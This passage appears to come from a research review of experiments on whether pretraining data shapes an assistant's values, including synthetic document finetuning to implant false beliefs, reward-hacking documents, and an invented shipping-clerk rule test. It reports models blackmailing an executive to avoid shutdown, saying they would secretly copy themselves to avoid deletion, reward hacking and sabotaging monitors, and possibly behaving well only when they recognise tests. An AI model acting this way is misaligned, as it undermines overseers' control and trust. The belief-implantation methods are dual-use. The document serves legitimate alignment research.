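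The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues from this that pretraining has a minor influence on an assistant's values. It points out that Claude cares about altruism and animals, as its makers do, although most people who write on the internet care less about them and most fictional robots have other interests. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that an assistant copies the average of its pretraining text. It is a weaker argument against selection, because selection allows post-training to pick a rare character, and the pretraining text includes people who care a great deal about animals.

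### Why documents about bad AIs might help

OpenAI's researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from salience. Both sets of documents discussed deception, oversight and sabotage at length, so training on either may have made the model more alert to these issues. The model could then learn good behaviour from fewer examples during RL, even if the documents had described bad behaviour. Alignment did improve during RL on every conversation test except the blackmail one. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis and say they have no good explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes worked better.

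This is hard to explain on a simple selection account, in which a document about a treacherous AI is evidence that AIs are treacherous. On that account, such documents should make the assistant worse, and documents about good AIs should make it better. If both make it better, the model is learning something the two sets have in common.

A more complicated selection story can be consistent with this. Suppose a base model gives equal weight to two characters, a cooperative AI that reports 60% of its own mistakes and a treacherous one that reports 40%. These numbers are invented. However far post-training shifts the weight between them, the model cannot report more than 60% of its mistakes. Now suppose documents about treacherous AIs move the two rates apart, to 95% and 5%, and also raise the weight of the treacherous character to 80%. Before post-training, the model reports only 23% of its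 mistakes, compared with 50% without the documents. But each training example of an honest report now multiplies the odds of the cooperative character by 19 instead of 1.5. After three examples, the model reports about 95% of its mistakes, compared with 55% without the documents.

This would also explain why the model trained on misaligned documents throughout did worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. The documents would be useful for both characters because they discuss both the option the AI takes and the one it rejects.

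But if this explanation is right, most of the improvement comes from documents that changed the characters themselves. That is construction rather than selection, although it happens before post-training. The explanation is also incomplete for OpenAI's experiment, because the post-training there consisted of mathematics, code and reasoning questions, and it isn't obvious why a correct proof should count as evidence for the cooperative character.

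Another possible explanation, which OpenAI also raises, is that the documents taught the model to recognise tests. Many of them describe AIs under evaluation, so a model trained on either set might notice that a blackmail scenario looks like a test and behave well for that reason. To distinguish this from salience, researchers could present the same choices in ordinary work with no hint of an evaluation and see whether the improvement remains.

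### The same documents at a different time

When Tice and colleagues first posted their results, a reader asked whether the early timing of the documents mattered or only their content. The reader proposed training an ordinary base model on the same number and kind of documents after pretraining, then giving it the same post-training. If the result were the same, the experiment would be evidence about the effect of the documents, but very little about pretraining as a stage.

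On the strict conditioning view, the same documents should have the same effect whether they come early or late, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. But selection in general only requires the character to be there when post-training begins.

The later version of *Alignment Pretraining* partly provides this control with its late-document models. Adding aligned documents after midtraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. On the article questions, the late-document models made misaligned choices 14% of the time, compared with 12% for the others. But the late-document models had about 500 million tokens of aligned documents and the others had about 5.5 billion, so the amount differed as well as the timing. Several of the researchers now work at a new organisation, Geodesic Research, which is moving away from full pretraining runs because,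 according to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, midtraining "can do the job" and lets them work with larger existing models.

### Planting an assistant character from the start

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing control in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They invented an assistant character and included it in pretraining from the first token. They used a classifier to find the harmful documents among about 500 million from the web, then had another model write short comments for all of those and for an equal volume of harmless text. The documents with comments made up about a tenth of the total.

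Each comment follows a special marker and is a first-person reflection, 53 tokens long on average, by a character who judges the preceding text against a written constitution and cites the relevant articles. The base model learns to predict both the web page, as usual, and what this character would say about it. SFT then uses the same marker for the assistant's turn, with 300,000 replies written in the character's manner. The researchers call this persona binding, because it ties the assistant to the character from pretraining.

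They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion on 500 billion tokens. One version had reflections throughout pretraining, and another had them only in midtraining, which here means the final part of pretraining. To keep the comparison fair, the second version went through all the annotated documents again in midtraining, but training adjusted its parameters only on the reflections. Both versions thus learned from the same words, though the second processed the annotated documents one extra time, which should have helped it if anything.

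Timing mattered a great deal for some measures. The models were tested on dilemmas the training had never targeted, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The larger model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late reflections, and 18 points less often than the one with none. It also did 14 points better on the harder questions about the constitution. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in its choices, whereas learning and creativity ranked highest for the late version and the models without reflections.

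Late reflections made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests) as early ones did. When Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction that controls refusal, or changed the marker for the assistant's turn, this resistance collapsed in every model, but the models with early reflections kept their lead on the dilemmas and the constitution questions. Refusing harmful requests and weighing truthfulness against other values may therefore have quite different origins, and a study that measures only refusals could miss this.

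The difference in timing counts against the strict conditioning view, since the same words had different effects at different times. It does not count against selection in the broader sense, because a network may form a fuller representation of a character that it learns alongside everything else. The result also seems to conflict with Alignment Pretraining, where late documents did nearly as well, but the tests may explain the difference. Its documents described AIs in situations much like those in the test questions, and a model could learn this quickly at the end. The reflections were comments on web pages, and what the model learned from them had to carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas.

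The binding experiment is better evidence for selection than anything in Alignment Pretraining. When Minder and colleagues used the ordinary replies from their source datasets for SFT, early reflections gave no advantage on the dilemmas. They helped only when the replies matched the planted character. The matched replies were not enough by themselves, since the model without reflections received them too and did not improve in this way. This is what one would expect if pretraining supplies a character and post-training connects the assistant to it.

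They also removed from SFT every example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The assistant with early reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of the usual rate on average, and the one without reflections never did. A model can cite an article without acting on it, and one that never encountered the article could hardly cite it. But the result shows that the finished assistant draws on the planted character for things post-training left out.

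Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training determines which character the assistant becomes but can't supply values the model did not pick up earlier. Their experiment is too limited to support this, because the post-training was a single round of SFT with no RL, and only 10% of its prompts concerned safety. Raising that share to 60% made little difference to the results on the dilemmas, but those prompts were mostly about harmful requests, which again differ from what the dilemmas test. Showing that post-training cannot install a value would require an experiment that trains hard for that value and still fails to produce it.

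Their results also raise a problem for the selection account. The model without reflections was pretrained on ordinary web text, which contains many people who care about truth and justice. It was then fine-tuned on 300,000 replies written by a model that was following the constitution. If modest fine-tuning selects an existing character, it should have selected one of those people, and the assistant should have ranked truthfulness near the top, but it did not. Perhaps a model with 3 billion parameters cannot represent a principled person well enough to apply the principles to a new dilemma, or perhaps the replies, most of which answered everyday requests, did little to distinguish a truthful character from a merely pleasant one.

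The advantage of early over late reflections on the dilemmas depended on model size, and was only about 4 points in the smaller models. In tests at that smaller scale, third-person reflections barely helped with the constitution questions. If this holds for larger models, the model has to be trained to write as the character, and training it on someone else's moral commentary is not enough.

The advantage on the dilemmas also persisted after further training on chemistry texts, although every model got worse. In Alignment Pretraining, the differences between the models after additional training on Python and multiple-choice questions were about the same as they had been after post-training.

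None of these experiments planted an unfamiliar value. Truthfulness, justice and obedience to developers have plenty of support in ordinary text, so the documents may have strengthened something the model had already learned from people. An experiment that planted one invented value, using a different amount of text in each run, would avoid this problem.

### What filtering leaves behind

If documents about AI shape the assistant, removing them from the pretraining data might show what post-training builds by itself. Tice and colleagues used a filter that removed any document that mentioned OpenAI, large language models or a fictional villain such as Skynet, and any document in which a word like "robot" appeared together with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and caught all 230 examples of negative writing about AI and similar beings in a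 hand-labelled test set.

The filter also removed many texts unrelated to misaligned AI. "Transformer" was on the list because it is the name of the standard design for language models, but the word also appears in texts about electrical equipment. One document it removed from the midtraining data was a news story about a landmine-detecting robot and a public discussion of military ethics. The filtered model therefore differed from the ordinary one in more than its expectations of AI.

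Filtering reduced the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31% before post-training. After post-training, the rate was 41% without filtering and 31% with it. Combining filtering with aligned documents added little to the effect of the documents alone, and O'Brien describes the gain from filtering as modest.

A base model that had encountered almost no writing about AI still preferred the aligned action in 69% of the article scenarios and 78% of the textbook ones, before anyone had trained it to be an assistant. The most likely source of this preference is text about people, since the model had seen too little writing about AI to have learned it mainly from stories about well-behaved machines. In the scenarios, an AI decides whether to conceal a mistake, exceed its authority or mislead a supervisor, and novels, news reports and workplace advice describe employees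 who face the same choices. Some of the preference may also come from wording, since the aligned options often sound more conscientious.

Filtering out text about AI removes evidence about AI characters but leaves human ones, such as honest clerks and scheming courtiers. If the filtered model becomes a good assistant, post-training may have built its values, or it may have selected a character like the honest clerk that the model had already learned. Filtering out harmful text doesn't settle the question either. Minder and colleagues trained a version of their model in which harmful documents contributed nothing to learning, and it ranked its values much as the unfiltered model did.

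*Social Priors* (2026) provides more direct evidence that text about people affects how an assistant treats them. Researchers trained the model Qwen3-32B on documents about the people who use AI, and compared this with training on the misaligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. They tried to exclude any description of how the assistant behaves, and report that the descriptions of users shaped how far models trust and cooperate. The exclusion was imperfect. For example, one document about users with bad intentions also described the assistant, as a system built for a world in which most people want to manipulate others.

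The most extreme filter available is to use only text published before a certain date. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* is a collection of models with 13 billion parameters, one of which was pretrained only on English text published before 1931. talkie-lm turned it into an assistant using examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and trained a modern model with the same architecture and amount of computation for comparison. The older text describes no chatbots and very few robots, but many butlers, secretaries and family doctors. Giving both models the same dilemmas, rewritten for a human secretary, would show how much of an assistant's conduct can come from text about people. Some modern values could still come from post-training, because a language model judged the older model's replies.

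## Implanting beliefs absent from pretraining

The experiments on pretraining data did not cover values that are absent from ordinary text. Researchers have run a similar experiment with factual claims, which are easier to invent and check than values. They choose a claim the model cannot have learned in pretraining, usually because it is false, and try to make the model believe it. If the model comes to believe some claims but not others, the pattern shows how far earlier learning limits what later training can add.

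### How synthetic document finetuning works

The usual way to implant a belief is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on machine-written articles, stories and reports that treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used SDF to implant 24 false claims. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is about 350°F.

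They start by writing a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the cake claim, the description could cover what a very hot oven does to the crust and why professional bakers prefer it. The detail matters because a bare claim leaves its consequences unexplained. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, a reader would want to know whether the year was still the same length.

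A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each kind, perhaps a trade magazine's guide to ovens for hotel kitchens, and writes them out in full. Finally, it criticises and revises them. Revision helped most when it made the documents state the claim more directly and agree better with the description, and much less when it made them more realistic.

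This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, for about $80. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false claim about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy.

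The model then learns to predict the documents token by token, as in pretraining. Most of these experiments applied SDF to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant that had already been through post-training, whereas midtraining takes place before post-training.

### Three tests of belief

A model that answers "450°F" when someone asks about cakes may have learned only a phrase. Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim deeply if it uses the claim to reason about distantly related questions, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge.

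To test distant inferences, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second model judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the true one.

To test how well the implanted belief withstood challenges, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. In a separate experiment, they made a reasoning model think for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. It rarely changed its position while reasoning. In one case, it mentioned that 350°F is commonly recommended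 but still answered 450°F.

For the internal test, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones by the model's activations. They trained one set of probes on ordinary facts and checked whether those probes classified implanted claims as true. In a stricter version, they added implanted statements, some true and some false, to the probes' training data and searched for any direction in the activations that distinguished the false ones.

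SDF did better on these tests than prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, the researchers had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and kept the best. Prompted models used the claim in distant inferences about as well as SDF models did, but often gave it up when challenged. Mechanistic editing directly changes the parameters that link a subject to an object, such as cakes to 350°F. Edited models mostly failed to use the claim in distant inferences. The ordinary probes classified most prompted claims as true even though models often gave up those claims when challenged, so passing an ordinary probe is fairly weak evidence of belief.

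The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents, 40,000, from fewer distinct prompts, the model answered direct questions just as well but did worse on distant inferences. An experimenter who wants to implant a value should therefore be wary of a corpus that repeats the same few dilemmas.

### Claims that pretraining contradicts

The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd, and SDF worked much better on the plausible ones.

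| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts | Could the strict probes expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the end of the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data | No |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of one event | In two of five cases |
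| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science | Yes |

The first three kinds of claim mostly survived the challenges, but egregious claims were fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but labelled it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

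To measure plausibility, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions before SDF and recorded how much probability it put on the false answers. These probabilities predicted how well SDF would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were much less predictive. The multiple-choice result directly measures how far a model's earlier learning limits what later training can install. Pretraining probably accounts for most of that learning, since the claims concern physics, cooking and the news, but Llama's post-training could also have affected the probabilities.

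Part of the correlation is unsurprising, because a model that already half believes a claim needs a smaller change to end up believing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of documents multiplies the odds of any claim by 1,000. A claim that starts at 1% then ends at 91%, while one that starts at 1 in 100,000 ends at about 1%, even though the documents were equally effective in both cases. If each document counted as independent evidence, a set twice as large would multiply the odds by a million and bring the second claim to 91% too. On this view, a claim that pretraining has made implausible takes more documents to implant, but it can still be implanted. The data fit this reasonably well. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones was still rising at 40,000.

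*What happens when you train models on false facts* describes an experiment on smaller models that used probes to track belief in statements related to an implanted claim, such as whether schools had revised their science curricula after the discovery of a new dwarf planet. Belief shifted most for the statements that the model had been most confident were true or false. This suggests that confidence alone offers little protection against change, though it doesn't contradict the main result, because a belief can move a long way and still end up weak. Training on false claims also made true and false statements generally harder to separate, which would pull confident beliefs towards uncertainty.

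Claims about events after the end of the model's training data were among the easiest to implant, which may be the most important result for the question of where values come from. Pretraining contained nothing about these events, so claims were hard to implant because they contradicted pretraining, not because they were absent from it. If values work the same way, a disposition that no character in the pretraining text has could still be easy to build, provided it doesn't conflict with how characters usually behave. Giving one's own copies no special trust might be such a disposition. Indifference to one's own deletion might be harder to build, like the belief that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, because almost everyone in the pretraining text wants to go on living.

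### Beliefs that depend on the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its system prompt. They wrote about 200 to 500 documents for each of roughly a thousand facts and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them, with the matching fact in the tags before each document. They then placed false facts the model had never trained on in the tags, and compared this model with 25 SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

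In a separate series of runs, belief in new facts rose steadily with the number of facts in training. On simple questions, it was 9% in the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When the facts contradicted the model's knowledge, the prompt-conditioned model used them in distant inferences nearly as often as full SDF models did. It did worse with events that happened after its training data ended, because it tended to cite the prompt as its source, which the researchers counted as a failure to believe.

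The models differed more when a user pushed back. The user first asked about the false fact, then said reliable sources contradicted it, and then claimed to have checked and told the model to correct itself. The original model still asserted the fact after both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. A further round of RL, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, raised this to 55%. Full SDF models kept asserting the fact more often than the prompt-conditioned model did, before or after the extra RL.

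Sutradhar and Roger also looked for unstated doubt by using a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words, and counting words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model read a false fact in the tags, but almost absent in the prompt-conditioned model. However, the training also made them much rarer when the model read false statements outside the tags, so it may have made the model less sceptical in general. The count also didn't predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would defend when challenged.

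These models may have learned to go along with the tags rather than believe what is in them. A larger, 27-billion-parameter version used the tagged facts about 90% of the time on simple questions, but it used them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that RL can teach a model to stop citing the prompt without changing what it believes. The same problem would arise in an experiment on values if a grader rewarded a model for sounding as though a value were its own.

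### Documents labelled as false

SDF works even when the documents are labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something untrue. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Neither warning made much difference except with egregious claims. When asked, the models easily recognised from the warnings that the documents were unreliable, but training on the documents implanted the claims anyway. Research from 2026 describes a broader tendency of models to overlook negations in their training documents, which it calls "negation neglect".

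This is a problem for the view that training works like Bayesian updating. A page labeled false is hardly evidence for its claims, so an ideal reasoner would barely change its mind after reading it. Slocum and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether the people and institutions in the documents seemed credible. Training apparently strengthens the link between cakes and 450°F regardless of the document's source.

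One variation fits the persona account better. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations and used a system prompt to tell the model that the facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model didn't believe the claims. They suggest that a role-playing part of the model absorbed the training, which did not change its usual truthful character. If so, what a model learns from a text depends partly on which character it is playing during training.

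Negation neglect also affects how researchers should write control documents. Suppose they want to teach a model that AI assistants trust a verified message from their own copy no more than one from a verified stranger. A control set full of sentences like "assistants do not treat their copies as strangers" might teach some of the value it is supposed to leave out. It would be safer to describe assistants that trust their copies more than strangers, and to add a second control set that never mentions copies.

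The control documents should contain about as much invented material as the main ones, because training on false documents can make a model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether invented minerals, rivers and companies were real. The original model gave an average probability of under 1% that they were, and the full SDF models gave 34%. Without a matched control, a researcher could mistake this credulity for an effect of the value.

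### From beliefs to values

Slocum and colleagues studied only facts and note that normative beliefs might behave differently. With values, it helps to distinguish between a model believing that assistants of its kind have a certain value, saying in the first person that it holds the value, and acting on it even when that means, for example, missing a deadline or getting a lower score. In the example of the copies, a model could know that assistants like itself are supposed to give copies no special trust, and say that it gives them none, but still skip the usual checks on a copy's work when time is short. Its behaviour near the deadline is the best evidence of its disposition.

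*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports an experiment in which a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented scientific consortium that, in 2027, declares certain advanced AIs to be moral persons. The model did well on most of the depth tests from *Believe It or Not*. In an interview about AI welfare, it called itself a moral person, although the documents had not included it among those AIs, and in one run it said it would secretly copy itself to another server to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, such as one where it was asked to delete an AI that had said it wanted to go on existing, it behaved much like the original model. The belief seemed to show up only with a cue, such as the year 2027. With at most five runs per scenario, the study could have missed small changes in behaviour.

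Sutradhar and Roger compared a belief about a goal with an instruction to pursue it. Their 27-billion-parameter model played Alex, an email assistant that learns it will be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. With no stated goal, the model resorted to blackmail in 11 of 60 runs. It did so in 23 runs when the system prompt told it that its primary goal was to get results rather than worry about ethics, and in 14 when the tags presented the same goal as a fact about Alex. The result with the tags is not clearly different from the result with no goal. However, the model may never have believed that the goal was its own. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed facts about its own situation, because they measured only its behaviour for those facts.

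*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares training on stated beliefs with training on facts. Fine-tuning models on liberal or conservative conversations affected their opinions less as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still changed their behaviour on a separate task that measured gender bias. Using SDF to teach models about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed their attitudes on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks.

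The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to action more readily than implanting facts does. That is plausible, since a person can learn a lot about factory farming without changing what they eat. But the two parts differed in topic as well as format, so it isn't clear which mattered. Format alone may not matter much, at least for facts, because Slocum and colleagues found that conversations could implant a claim as effectively as documents did if the model learned to predict both speakers' words. A fairer comparison would train one model on a value presented as a fact about assistants and another on the same value presented as a preference the assistant states, then test both on the same choices where acting on the value requires a sacrifice.

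Material that looks factual can also change a model's outlook. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found that fine-tuning on narrow, factually defensible data, such as workplace policies, caused broad ideological shifts on unrelated topics. Putting a few of the same examples in the prompt revealed the direction of the shift, and fine-tuning then pushed the model further. The prompting result suggests that the model already linked the examples to an ideology, as selection would predict. Descriptions of an assistant can change its behaviour too. Hu, Wright and colleagues found this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using documents about Claude's cheating.

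### Overriding a link and adding one

The clearest case of a model whose statements don't match what it learns is in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in RL can become broadly misaligned. A system prompt that calls the hacking acceptable during training can prevent this misalignment, and *Shallow Beliefs* tests whether training on documents before RL can do the same.

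They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and to approve of its own hacked answers. Then they trained it with RL on coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating.

The documents did not prevent misalignment. On a combined measure from 0 (least misaligned) to 1, the runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. The system prompt, by contrast, kept models without the documents about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Training on the documents had already raised misalignment somewhat before RL, mainly in one scenario about sabotaging a monitoring system, but the difference between the two groups remained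 when the researchers left that scenario out.

In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents introduced a new association by describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same RL, the model cited consequences much more often when explaining its answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone. Li and colleagues had similarly used documents to link a taste for certain cheeses to pro-American values. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but struggles to override an existing one. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since the documents that failed to override an existing association contained more than three times as many tokens.

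This matches the pattern for facts, where those that contradicted pretraining were harder to implant than those merely absent from it. It also supports the selection account's claim that associations from pretraining shape the effects of later training. One weakness of the comparison is that the new link affected the reasons a model gave, while the misalignment tests also measured its actions, including whether it would frame a colleague. The second experiment might therefore have succeeded partly because a model's words are easier to change than its actions. A better version would link reward hacking to a new action that the model has a reason to avoid, such as giving up points to finish a task in an unusual order.

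Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break. Negation neglect might explain why, because a text arguing that hacking is not a sign of misalignment has to mention the two together. Researchers could test this with documents that describe reward hacking as ordinary quality testing and never mention alignment.

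## Teaching invented rules and motives

Jose and Stastny found it easier to give a model a new association than to override an old one. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, describes similar experiments with motives. The researchers invented a job and a set of rules for it, taught the rules to base models through documents, and checked whether later fine-tuning made the models follow them. No character in the pretraining text followed these rules, so the experiments come closer than earlier ones to testing a value that pretraining did not supply.

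### The shipping world

In the invented world, AI clerks decide which crew makes each trading voyage. A clerk receives a docket that lists the voyages and the crews bidding for them, with each crew's record and price. Each clerk has one of two motives. Under the profit motive, the clerk chooses the crew with the lowest total price, because the payment for the voyage is the same whoever sails. Under the Qalvori Charter, the clerk applies seven rules, none of which mentions money.

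Three of the rules decide which crews qualify. A crew must be skilled enough for the voyage, have made fewer than three voyages that week, and have any specialty the voyage requires. The other four rank the crews that qualify. The voyage goes to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. A tie goes to the crew that has waited longest since its last voyage, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry rank.

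One docket from the fine-tuning data has a single voyage of difficulty 4, which takes three sailors five days and requires a specialty in tide timing. All five crews have the specialty, and the only relevant difference between their records is skill.

| Crew | Skill | Fixed fees | Daily rate per sailor | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 105 | 20 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 285 | 15 | 510 |
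| Ilyan | 3 | 345 | 30 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 290 | 35 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 215 | 45 | 890 |

Only Kest has a skill of at least 4, so a clerk who follows the Charter picks Kest. Kest is also the cheapest, so a clerk who wants profit picks Kest too. The demonstration gives only the answer "Kest", so it doesn't show which motive the clerk had.

The Charter doesn't depend on price, so the researchers can make it conflict with the profit motive by changing only the prices. If Kest's fixed fees were 360 coins higher, Kest would cost 765 coins, one and a half times as much as Uvara. The Charter would still favour Kest, but the profit motive would favour Uvara. In the tests, the crew that the Charter favoured cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

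### Three models and three stages of training

The researchers midtrained three versions of each base model. The Charter model trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, and the profit model trained on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They mixed each set of documents half and half with ordinary text. The control model trained on the same total amount of text, all of it ordinary.

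The two sets of documents were closely matched. A language model that knew neither motive planned the titles, audiences and formats, which ranged from memos and audit reports to blog posts. A second model then wrote each planned document twice, once for each motive. About half the documents worked through a case to a decision, and the rest only described how clerks behave. No document was meant to bring up the other motive in order to deny it, so negation neglect should not have been a problem. For GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model at 110 billion parameters, each set had about 47 million tokens, and training made four passes through it.

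In the second stage, all three versions received the same SFT on 100 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers. In the third, they trained on 8,192 dockets with the correct assignments. The researchers varied only which motive these demonstrations fitted. They then tested the models on dockets where the Charter and the profit motive favour different crews.

The table shows how often each version of GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter's crew and how often the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named some other crew or were unreadable.

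| Demonstrations in the last stage | Charter model: Charter / cheapest | Control model: Charter / cheapest | Profit model: Charter / cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% / 14% | 16% / 7% | 19% / 30% |
| All fit both motives | 90% / 7% | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% |
| 2% favour profit, the rest fit both | 13% / 82% | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% |
| 2% favour the Charter, the rest fit both | 92% / 5% | 77% / 9% | 38% / 46% |
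| All favour the Charter | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 92% / 1% |

### Demonstrations that fit both motives

After demonstrations that fitted both motives, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The demonstrations were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. This is what the conditioning view predicts for evidence that fits two characters equally well.

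Relative to the control model, training on the Charter documents multiplied the odds of choosing the Charter's crew over the cheapest one by about 19, and training on the profit documents multiplied the odds of the opposite choice by about 12. So in this model, the invented rules were at least as easy to teach as the familiar motive. This fits the results on implanted facts, where claims that were merely absent from pretraining were among the easiest to teach.

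Before the demonstrations, the Charter documents had hardly affected this choice. The Charter model and the control model both chose the Charter's crew a little over twice as often as the cheapest one. The comparison is rough, since 57% of the control model's answers were unreadable, but Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern. The documents seem to have given the model a description of a kind of clerk, and the demonstrations then seem to have led it to act as that clerk. That looks like selection when compared with the midtrained model, but the clerk was not in the pretraining text, so later training had to build it first.

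The effect depended on the size of the model and the amount of text. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time whichever documents it had trained on. After training on 1 million tokens of Charter documents, the 12-billion-parameter version followed the Charter 18% of the time, no more than its control. After 50 million tokens, that rose to 65%.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the experiment by Li and colleagues in which documents linked a taste for cream cheese either to affordability or to American values. If fine-tuning on the taste brings out the value, the two stages together should raise a score T for that value by more than the sum of their separate effects:

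T(both) − T(documents only) − T(fine-tuning only) + T(neither) > 0

The researchers tested this for both values in six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The documents about America made three of the models more pro-American without the fine-tuning than with it. The effect in the shipping experiment was much stronger, perhaps because the documents described the same task that the researchers later used to train and test the models.

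### What 164 examples can change

The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that conflicted with the model's documents. The Charter model then followed the Charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. More documents gave little protection. After a billion tokens of Charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air still followed the Charter only 17% of the time when 2% of the demonstrations favoured profit.

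The researchers found this surprising, but the conditioning view predicts it. Of the 8,192 demonstrations, 8,028 fit both motives, so they are no evidence about which motive the clerk has. The other 164 fit the profit motive but not the Charter. If each were only twice as likely under the profit motive, together they would multiply its odds by 2¹⁶⁴. The odds actually rose by a factor of about 80, which six or seven such examples should achieve. By this standard, the Charter model gave up its motive too slowly.

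The control model's results also show that when a few examples are enough to bring out a disposition, this tells us little about where the disposition came from. The model had never read about the Charter, yet 164 examples that favoured the Charter raised its rate of following it from 37% to 77%. It had probably had thousands of chances to learn the Charter's rules from the demonstrations that fitted both motives, so that the 164 examples only affected which rules it used. When all the demonstrations favoured the Charter, the control model followed it 98% of the time on the rules it had practised. SFT can therefore build an invented rule without documents, at least when it demonstrates the rule directly.

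The result from a different mix of demonstrations fits the conditioning view less well. In this mix, 80% fitted both motives, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. On the conditioning view, the conflicting examples should cancel out and the documents should determine the motive, but most of the documents' effect disappeared. A defender of the view could reply that a third character, who follows the Charter about half the time, fits these demonstrations better than a pure Charter clerk or a pure profit-seeker.

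A test with fixed prices also suggests something in between. After demonstrations that fitted both motives, the Charter model kept choosing the Charter's crew however much more that crew cost. After 164 profit examples, it chose that crew much less often as the extra cost rose. A model that had switched completely to the profit motive would choose the cheapest crew however small the price difference. This model may have been weighing the Charter against the money, or it may have failed to notice small price differences. It had to add up every quote without writing anything down, and the researchers had already widened the price gaps in their data because models struggled with narrow ones.

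In conversation, the two Charter models were almost indistinguishable. They did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter, recited its criteria when asked how they would choose a crew, and preferred rules to profit in questions about other businesses. This is another case of a model endorsing a value it doesn't act on.

It was also hard to bring the Charter clerk back with a prompt. Reminding Gemma 27B models that they were AI dispatchers made little difference, and neither did telling them to follow the Charter by name. Only a prompt that listed the rules had much effect. If training had stored a complete character under the name "Charter", using the name should have worked well.

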